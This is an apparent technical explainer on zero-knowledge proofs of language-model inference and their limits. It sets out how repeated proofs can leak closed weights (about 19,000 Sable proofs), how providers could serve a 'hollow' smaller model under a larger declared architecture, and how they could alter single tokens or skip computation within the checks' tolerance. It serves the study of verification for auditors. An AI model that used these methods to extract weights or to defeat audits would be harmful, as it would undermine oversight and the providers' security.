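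Proofs of inference can leak weights in the same way because the provider commits to its weights once and then has to tie every answer to that commitment, usually by opening a few random places in the committed weights. A single proof can't disclose much, since one from *Sable* is 141 megabytes, while the weights of the model it covers, Qwen2.5-32B, fill about 32 gigabytes. But each proof opens different places, so customers who keep every proof they receive can collect more of the weights over time.

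### How the openings add up

Tomer Solberg's *Sable* calculates how many proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The calculation starts from the code that stretches the weights before the provider hashes them. In the earlier example, this code turned the weights 3 and 5 into the list 3, 5, 7, 9. Any two numbers from that list are enough to work out the line they lie on, and so the original weights. *Sable* stretches a column of 8,388,608 weights into 16,777,216 values, and any half of those values is enough to work out the whole column.

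The stretched values are in groups of four, with 4,194,304 groups per column. Each proof opens 153 randomly chosen groups in every column, or about one in 27,000. If no two proofs opened the same group, a client would hold half of them after about 13,700 proofs. Some groups are opened more than once, so the client's share grows more slowly, averaging 1 − e^(−153*T*/4,194,304) after *T* proofs.

| Proofs collected | Share of the stretched weights disclosed |
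|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 30.6% |
| 19,000 | 50.0% |

After about 19,000 proofs, the provider has given the client as many equations as there are unknown weights. The client can then solve them to recover every weight without breaking any cryptographic assumption.

On the GPU Solberg used, making 19,000 proofs for texts of 4,096 tokens would take about 20 days, cost the provider roughly $1,200 and produce 2.7 terabytes of files. A provider with many GPUs would release that many proofs much sooner. Proving only short answers wouldn't help, since a proof opens 153 groups per column however short the text is. Capping the proofs per customer wouldn't help much either, because customers could pool theirs. Song requires secrecy to hold against anyone who has the proofs, since recipients can forward them.

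Nor is 19,000 a safe quota. The calculation shows when full recovery becomes straightforward, but it gives no guarantee that 18,000 proofs are harmless.

Solberg concludes that a provider who served a closed model with this prover "would therefore publish it", and that the system as built is for open-weight models. A closed model would need a hiding commitment, which Solberg plans to add along with the missing zero-knowledge layers.

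Hiding the weights would also prevent outsiders from checking their range directly. The equations in *Sable* are reliable only if every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, because values outside that range could wrap around. With an open model, anyone can confirm the range by recomputing the commitment from the downloaded file. The owner of a closed model would have to prove the range separately for each release.

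The same proofs also disclose values that the model computed from the customer's text. One proof can cover several texts, but whoever checks it needs all the prompts and answers. Solberg therefore allows this only when all the texts come from one customer or when the checker is an auditor entitled to see them all.

### Weights opened one neuron at a time

A faster kind of proof discloses weights more directly. Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking a small random part of the computation, though the proofs are somewhat larger. They tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B.

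The provider commits to the activations, the values that the model's neurons took while it computed the answer. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer, and the provider opens its activation and those of all the neurons that feed into it. The client multiplies each incoming activation by the matching weight, adds up the products, applies the activation function and compares the result with the opened value. It then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check there, continuing back to the input.

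The first method tried was to check single neurons anywhere in the network. In experiments, a substituted model's activations usually differed only in the late layers, so the substitute would probably pass a check in an early layer. Checking a whole path back to the input, which the provider cannot alter, caught the substitution.

The client needs the weights at every step. A client that holds the model can read them from its own copy and learns nothing new. But the method is meant for clients that cannot handle so large a model, which must receive the weights for each neuron on the path, with evidence that the weights match a commitment.

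In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, one path directly discloses 4,096 weights. These can come from the middle of the model, whereas queries to commercial language models have never recovered a weight below the last layer. If every neuron is equally likely to come up, 4,096 paths would disclose about 63% of the layer, and 19,000 would disclose about 99%. The weights leak steadily from the first check, while the stretched weights in *Sable* become fully solvable at a threshold.

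Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge and reveals information about the model. They discuss possible ways to add secrecy and expect the result would still be much faster than existing proof systems. A closed model would need that secrecy because the protocol relies on repeated checks. They recommend it for large-scale auditing, where many queries make cheating more likely to be caught, but without zero knowledge each extra check also discloses more of the weights.

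### Why a hiding commitment runs out

FlashProve protects the places it opens by mixing random values with the weights beforehand, but this protection is finite. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, and the provider picks a random number, 4, and replaces the line 3 + 2*x* with the curve 3 + 2*x* + 4*x*(*x* − 1). The curve still equals 3 at *x* = 0 and 5 at *x* = 1, but the provider commits only to its values at 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 15, 33, 59 and 93.

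A verifier who sees only the 15 learns nothing about the weights, because any pair of weights could produce it with some choice of random number. A verifier who also sees the 33 can work out that three times the second weight minus the first is 12. Adding the 59 leaves only one curve of this form that fits all three values, and that curve gives both weights.

So one random number protects one opening. A provider can add more random numbers to protect more openings, but it has to decide how many when it makes the commitment. For commitments based on hashing, Song states the general rule that if every proof publicly opens places in the same stretched list, the number of opened places eventually equals the number of weights plus the number of random values, and then anyone can decode the list. Adding fresh random values to each proof does not prevent this, because the verifier still has to read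 places in the committed list.

*Sable* puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches per commitment. At the published speed of 3.7 minutes for a batch of 24 requests, one GPU would take nearly five years to reach it, and a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. If a provider proved each request separately so that customers didn't have to wait, each request would presumably count as a batch, and the commitment would cover 688,127 requests instead of 16.5 million. Either number is enough for occasional audits, but small for the consumer products that Anthropic mentions among possible uses.

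Past the limit, the weights are no longer guaranteed to stay secret. A later proof could still be sound, so customers would have no reason to object, and they cannot know how many proofs other people have received. The provider therefore has to count the proofs itself, across every machine that makes them.

Before reaching the limit, a provider could commit to the same weights again with new random values, which takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick. But a hiding commitment reveals nothing about its contents, so a regulator who had approved the old commitment could not tell whether the new one was to the same model. To show that it had not switched models, the provider would have to supply a proof linking the two commitments or let an auditor compare them.

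According to Song, the computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's soundness and secrecy cover only single requests, and nobody has yet formalized the zero-knowledge property for batches. This doesn't mean that batches leak, but a provider who wants the best-checked guarantee would have to prove requests one at a time, at more than six times the GPU cost. FlashProve's comparatively low cost and the figure of 16.5 million requests both depend on batching.

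### Opening the weights inside the proof

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by keeping the opened values secret. The provider uses these values, and the hashes that connect them to the commitment, as secret inputs to a zero-knowledge proof that the values match the commitment. A customer can see which positions the proof checked but not what they contain. Each proof also masks everything that depends on the weights with fresh random values, so information about the weights doesn't accumulate from one proof to the next.

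Song's bound on how much the proofs could leak covers up to 2^48 proofs, about 281 trillion. That number is an assumption about how long the service runs and how busy it is, not the point at which the random values run out.

Checking hashes inside a proof usually takes a lot of computation, but the checks for the unlimited commitment add little to these proofs. In Song's 65-minute proof for Qwen3-0.6B, opening the weights accounted for about 0.2% of the values the prover had to commit to.

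It does need longer preparation. Once for each set of weights, the provider publishes a proof that it stretched the weights correctly, that each weight is valid in the declared number format, and that the whole numbers in later proofs match the weights it actually runs. For Qwen3-0.6B, making this proof took an hour on a consumer GPU, and checking the 353-megabyte file took a minute. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same GPU would need about four weeks for Maverick, far longer than FlashProve's 39 minutes.

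Song has argued on paper that the slower version of the design keeps the weights secret over many proofs and many customers. The computer-checked part covers the core of that argument, that random values hide what a single proof discloses. For the faster version, which made the 450-second proof, Song has so far only tested the masking at small sizes. The 1.49-second test on Qwen3-30B-A3B revealed 16.8 megabytes of weights to the verifier.

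A company that wants to start proving answers from a closed model today would be safer with FlashProve, as long as it counts its batches. Song's commitment is the better design for a service that issues proofs continuously, but the system around it is not yet ready to protect a model's weights.

### What the secrecy rests on

In the curve example, the opened value 15 reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The unopened values have weaker protection because the provider publishes hashes that depend on them, and someone who could reverse those hashes could read the values. The secrecy of both FlashProve and Song's design therefore depends on the computational assumption that certain calculations are infeasible.

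| System | What a proof discloses about the weights | What keeps the rest secret |
|---|---|---|
| *Sable* | Stretched weights, and random blends of weights | No guarantee, and after about 19,000 proofs nothing is left to protect |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Actual weights along a path, if the client lacks the model | No guarantee |
| FlashProve | Masked values only, up to the batch limit | A computational assumption about a hash function |
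| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Masked values only, with no opening limit | Computational assumptions about hash functions and about AES, a standard encryption method |

Song's prover needs the assumption about AES because of how it saves memory. Storing all the random values for a large proof would take too much space, so the prover uses AES to generate them from a short key whenever it needs them, and erases the key at the end. The values hide the weights only if nobody without the key can distinguish AES output from random numbers.

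Song also warns providers never to restore the random values from a saved copy of a machine's state. Server operators routinely save and restore machines, and a prover that resumed from a saved state could use the same random values for two different proofs, letting a customer cancel them out.

The provider also needs to protect the key that drives the model's random draws. Someone who stole it would know which random numbers produced each answer, and could use every published answer to narrow down the scores the model gave to the possible tokens. A stolen key would not help anyone fake a proof, because soundness is argued for even against a cheater who knows all the provider's secrets.

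Secrecy also has to last longer than soundness. A customer who checks a proof today loses little if someone learns to forge such proofs in ten years. But the customer may still have the proof, and the provider cannot take it back. If the hash function failed in ten years, the weights in today's commitments could be exposed. That might matter little for an ordinary commercial model, which would be obsolete by then, but more for a model kept secret because of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic expects FlashProve's hashes to withstand quantum computers, while Song does not claim security in the standard model of an attacker with a quantum computer.

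### The architecture is usually public

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference normally hide only the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual setup, where the public statement contains the architecture, the request, the answer and a commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce the answer. In this setup the verifier has to know the architecture, because it determines which equations the proof must satisfy.

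FlashProve also makes the architecture's main dimensions public, according to Song. Meta has already published Maverick's, but some owners of closed models try to keep theirs secret. OpenAI, for instance, asked Carlini's team to withhold the widths of two of its models. A provider that used such proofs for a closed model would give every customer the width for free, along with the number of layers and other dimensions that the team's queries did not reveal.

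The architecture alone doesn't let anyone run the model, but it can help someone who has another way to attack it. Spielman's team, for instance, recovered weights from an SGX enclave in an attack that assumed the network's architecture was already known. Competitors can also use the architecture to estimate how much computing each answer takes, and so the provider's costs.

Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) treat architecture privacy as a goal in its own right. They report that no earlier approach combined it with very short proofs and proving time that grows linearly with the computation. They attribute this partly to the lack of a compact commitment to a whole network, and propose a framework that breaks a network into a graph of matrix computations.

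Song commits to the architecture along with the weights and tries to keep the proof from revealing the architecture. It pads every proof to 8 megabytes, and the number of checks does not depend on the model's structure. For long texts, the planned design rounds the length up to the next power of two, which reveals no more than the token count on the customer's bill.

Even with these measures, a customer could learn roughly how large a closed model is, because each proof belongs to a public profile that fixes the model's rough dimensions. The customer might also be able to tell a mixture of experts from a model that uses all its weights for every token, because Song has put off making different kinds of architecture look alike.

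### When no proof arrives

A provider can also leak information by failing to produce a proof. In Song's system, the proof covers randomly chosen blocks of the computation and checks that their recorded results are close enough to the exact ones. An honest chip's rounding may occasionally fall outside the allowed range in one of those blocks, leaving the provider unable to prove the answer. Whether this happens depends on secret values inside the model. Someone who didn't know the weights could not predict which requests would fail, so each failure reveals something about them.

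Strict zero knowledge does not allow even rare failures of this kind. If one answer in 2^20 (about a million) cannot be proved, a customer who sends that many requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song shows that this is enough to distinguish the real service from a simulation that has no access to the weights, and the formal definition of secrecy requires the two to be indistinguishable.

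The practical danger to the weights is much smaller than the formal result might suggest. Whether a proof arrives reveals at most one bit per request, while Maverick's weights, at 4 bits each, contain 1.6 trillion bits. A hidden system prompt is more exposed because it may contain only a few thousand bits. Rounding can also depend on how many requests the provider processes together, so Song warns that failures could leak information between customers.

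Song solves this by deriving the allowed range for each operation from limits on how much the hardware and software can round. If they stay within those limits, an honest provider can always produce a proof. Early measurements exceeded the limits because PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, by default keeps some partial sums in a less precise format when it processes long prompts. In two of the weight tables that Song checked in each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 rows of results fell outside the allowed range, by as much as 31 times. Forcing the software to use more precise sums and scores fixed this but reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

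Song points out that disguising such a failure as an outage would still leak information, because the announcement would depend on the hidden values of one customer's request. An outage is safe to announce if the provider decided on it from public information alone, such as planned maintenance or a software bug found in offline tests. If a live request fails, Song recommends that the provider disclose the failure and then fix or withdraw the faulty configuration, which limits the leak to requests made before the change.

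The problem also affects proofs based on integer models. The integer model in *Sable* has no defined result if a value leaves its permitted range, so an honest prover has to stop. If the model is open, the client can rerun the calculation to confirm that the prover had to stop. The client of a closed model would have to trust the provider about this, and would also learn that its request had pushed a hidden value out of range.

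FlashProve would fail much more often if a provider kept serving the original 16-bit model, because the integer model often ranks a different token first. Each failure would show the customer a place where the two versions of the secret model give different outputs.

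## What an accepted check leaves unproved

Suppose a customer asks a FlashProve service for the capital of France, gets the answer "Paris", and their computer accepts the proof. The proof shows only that someone holds weights matching a particular commitment, and that the integer model built from those weights produces "Paris" next. An attested answer supports a similar conclusion, but the customer has to trust the chip maker.

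Both checks identify the weights only by a number. Someone still has to connect that number to the model that the company advertised, the evaluator tested or the regulator approved.

### Who publishes the commitment

If the weights are open, customers can check for themselves that the commitment in a proof is to the published model. *Sable* converts the 16-bit weights into an integer model deterministically, so anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the conversion, recompute the commitment and compare it with the one in the proof.

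Even when a model's weights are public, a verifier can't always check that the commitment matches them. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick but, according to *Sable*, started from a 4-bit version released by a third party. A proof against a commitment to those weights is about the third party's version, which may not behave exactly like Meta's. FlashProve also mixes secret random values into the commitment, so nobody can recompute it from the published weights alone.

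Outsiders can't download closed weights. The provider publishes the commitment, as Constantin describes, and outsiders must trust the provider's claim about which model it fixes. How much this matters depends on whom they suspect.

The arrangement works well for customers who suspect a reseller of substituting a cheaper model. If the developer publishes the commitment to its model's weights on its own website, a reseller that does this cannot produce a matching proof. Customers need to get the commitment from the developer, because a reseller that supplied its own could commit to the cheaper model and truthfully prove that that model produced every answer.

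If customers suspect the developer, the commitment is much less useful, because the developer chooses both the weights and the name. A company could commit to its mid-sized model, sell it under the name of its flagship and pass every check. Customers would still have some protection, because the company couldn't change the weights later without publishing a new commitment.

A developer could also show one commitment to an evaluator and another to the public. The evaluator can prevent this by printing the commitment in its report, so that customers can compare it with the one their software uses. A regulator could approve the commitment instead of the model's name. The developer could then call the model whatever it liked, but every retrained version would need a new approval.

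An auditor who visits the developer can recompute the commitment from the weights and the random values to confirm which file it was made from. But the auditor still needs the developer's own records to know whether that file is the flagship model.

### A large model on paper

An accepted proof doesn't show that the provider served customers with a model of the declared size. *Hollow-LLM Attack*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on services in which the architecture is public, the weights are secret but committed, and the provider makes proofs when a customer or auditor asks for them. The provider declares a large architecture and commits to weights that fit it but always give the same answers as a smaller model. It then serves customers with the smaller model and, when asked for a proof, makes one for the large architecture. The proof is valid because the committed weights, run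 through the declared architecture, do produce that answer.

The paper stresses that this is not a flaw in zero-knowledge proofs, because the proof correctly establishes that the equations hold. The mistake is to treat the proof as evidence of how much computing the provider did. The paper finds versions of this mistake in public explanations by Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and by the market data company CoinGecko. Both describe proofs of language model inference as including details such as the model's size.

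The three researchers at the University of Southern California tested the attack with a model of 6 layers and a width of 512, which they declared as 12 layers and a width of 1,024. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write each token. The hollow model ran at the small model's speed and gave the small model's answers. Its proofs were 88.3 kilobytes, the same size as the honest large model's, and took almost exactly as long to make. The models were tiny and the prompts only 64 tokens long, but the algebra behind the result doesn't depend on scale. The tests don't show whether customers of a real service would notice.

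Providers can have an economic incentive to exaggerate a model's size. Companies advertise parameter counts, users tend to associate larger models with more reliable answers, and prices and resource quotas often follow the declared size. A provider that exaggerates can charge for a large model while paying to run a smaller one.

This cheat works best when proofs are rare, because the computing needed for a proof depends on the model's declared size. At FlashProve's overhead, a provider that proved every answer would use less than 2% of its computing to serve customers, so a smaller model would save it very little. If it proved only one answer in a thousand to keep proofs practical, serving would take more than 90% of its computing, and the cheat would be worthwhile.

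The attack does limited harm to a customer who has tested the service, because the tests measured the small model's real ability. According to the paper, only modest exaggeration is likely to go unnoticed. The problem is worse for an inspector who uses proofs to account for a data centre's chip time. In the paper's tests, the hollow model needed only 32% to 42% of the time taken by an honest model of the declared size, and a government breaking an agreement could use the spare time for forbidden work.

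The paper doesn't cover open weights, which outsiders can examine, or attested hardware. A provider whose attested program ran every step of the declared architecture would save no computation.

### How much of a reply the proof covers

Even if a customer has the right commitment, an accepted proof may cover only part of an answer. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof checks one token by default. It shows which token the integer model would rank first after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. That text is an input, so any model could have written it. Covering a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs. At the published speeds, these would take up to 77 minutes of GPU time and fill 9.4 gigabytes, and the customer would need more than two hours to check them.

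The default also suits only a service that always picks the top-scoring token. A model that draws at random and gives its top token a 66.5% chance will pick another token about a third of the time. FlashProve doesn't check these draws. It also doesn't check where a reply should end, so a provider that cuts an answer short can still prove that the model produced the shorter text.

| System | Tokens that the proof covers | Random draws | Where the reply ends |
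|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default | One, the integer model's top choice | Not checked | Not checked |
| FlashProve, optional mode | Every token of a stored reply, by a looser standard | Not checked | Not checked |
| *Sable* | Every token, exactly | Checked | Checked |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | A random sample, with a set tolerance for bad ones | Checked in the sample | Covered by the design |

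By default, FlashProve-Next lets just under half of the computation or the tokens break the rules. Song designed it to catch providers that cut costs, and a stricter limit makes proofs take more work to produce. Changing what an answer says can require altering far less. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" may take one token, and a random sample would usually miss it. Song lists such small changes among the things the design does not try to prevent. An intruder on the provider's servers who altered a few words could go undetected, whereas *Sable*'s exact proof would fail.

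A provider could also skip some computation and stay within the check's tolerance. When a model relates each token to the earlier ones, many of the earlier tokens barely affect the result, so skipping them need not cause more error than ordinary rounding does. On Qwen3-4B, Song found that this could save at most 12% to 15% of the computation for a text of 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Requiring the provider to record one more value lowered these limits to 6% to 8% and 19% to 37%. They are upper bounds because the measurement assumed that the provider knew in advance which tokens to skip. The design requires providers to publish the figure for each model and text length.

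Song also estimates that one cheat built around the proof system's own checks could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how much this cheat would harm the answers. Song leaves it out of scope as exotic because its steps would serve no purpose except to satisfy the checks, but that is a weak reason to ignore a cheat that could save so much work.

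An accepted check in the first version doesn't show that a web page or database the model consulted was accurate, or that the model reasoned as much as it could have. It also doesn't cover sampling settings that the customer chooses, such as the temperature. If a second model writes the reasoning summary that customers see, the provider would have to commit to that model separately.

### Proving a test score

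Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's own benchmark scores when the weights are secret. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that the developer run its model on a test and make a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and calculate the score.

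Later, a customer can challenge the developer to prove an ordinary answer against the same hash. If the proof passes, the tested model produced that answer. South and colleagues suggest challenging answers at random or when one looks suspicious, and note that each proof covers only the answer challenged.

Publishing all the proofs also reveals all the test answers, which a competitor could use for training. The developer can avoid this with a further proof that combines the results into a single score, but outsiders can then no longer look for problems that don't show up in the score. In the paper's example, a facial recognition model with good overall accuracy can be much more accurate on white and male faces than on others.

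In 2024 the method worked only for very small models. Proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, so a 100-token answer would have taken 77 hours on one machine.

FlashProve makes some tests of large models practical, and its one-token default suits multiple-choice questions. A thousand questions with one-token answers would need about 2.6 hours of GPU time for a model like Maverick. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes, and one computer could check them in under five hours.

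A developer that knows the questions beforehand can still train its model on them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by fixing the order of events. The auditor first announces what the score will measure and which values are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, and finally proves its model's score on them.

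The score can measure how well the model predicts text, whether it seems to have memorised a particular passage, how it handles requests it should refuse, or how much worse it does on one group's data than on another's. Liang's team credit the last of these checks to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, whose 2024 work covered audits that keep the weights secret but make the architecture public. *zkLLMPoT* also keeps the weights secret and the architecture public.

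Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens. The team timed the operations separately, so these figures don't show how long a complete audit would take. The method also doesn't prove how the developer trained the model. Proofs of training exist for small networks, but Liang and colleagues report that one system needed about 15 minutes for every training step of VGG-11, an image classifier.

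A proved score offers some protection against hollow models, because a small model inside a large declared architecture still gets the small model's score. But the score is only as informative as the test, as South and colleagues concede. It is also measured on the integer model, so it applies to what customers receive only if the provider serves that version or one that behaves very similarly.

### From a tested model to a customer's answer

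Suppose a regulator allows hospitals to use a closed model only after an evaluator has tested its medical advice. A hospital later receives an answer and wants to know whether it came from the approved model. The table assumes that the developer uses the best available evidence for each link between the test and the answer.

| Link | Evidence | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This file contains the developer's flagship model | Company records, perhaps with an auditor's visit | The developer's records |
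| The integer model behaves like the flagship | Tests of both versions | Whoever has access to both |
| The commitment fixes that integer model | An auditor recomputes it from the weights and random values | The auditor |
| The committed model gave these test answers | A proof for each answer, on questions chosen after the commitment | The choice of questions |
| The answers deserve this score | A proof of the calculation, if a program can do the marking | Any person or other model that marks the answers |
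| The hospital's software uses the approved commitment | A comparison with the value in the evaluator's report | The source of the report |
| The committed model wrote the hospital's answer | A proof of the answer | Whatever the proof doesn't cover, which is all but one token under FlashProve's default |

The regulator can remove the first three links by approving the integer model itself and requiring the provider to serve it. Whether that model is the flagship then no longer matters, because the test and the hospital's proof refer to the same commitment. The provider would have to give up its usual serving software.

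Marking the answers is harder to secure. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but a doctor or another model usually has to judge medical advice. The proofs would show that the committed model wrote the advice, but the hospital would have to trust the evaluator's judgement of its quality. An evaluator that wants to reuse the questions may also keep them secret. South and colleagues suggest that a developer could then publish only a hash of the test, which shows that the questions stayed the same but not that they were good.

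Even when the weights match, the evaluation may not apply to the hospital's version of the model if the evaluator tested it without the hidden system prompt that version uses. The same weights can give different advice under different instructions. The commitment in Song's design includes the hidden prompts, so a changed prompt would produce a different commitment. If the commitment covers only the weights, the evaluator has to know the hospital's prompt and test the model with it.

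A hospital that regularly checks a random sample of the answers it receives has good evidence about the rest. A hospital that never asks for a proof has to rely on other customers' checks, which protect it only if the provider can't tell which customers will ask.
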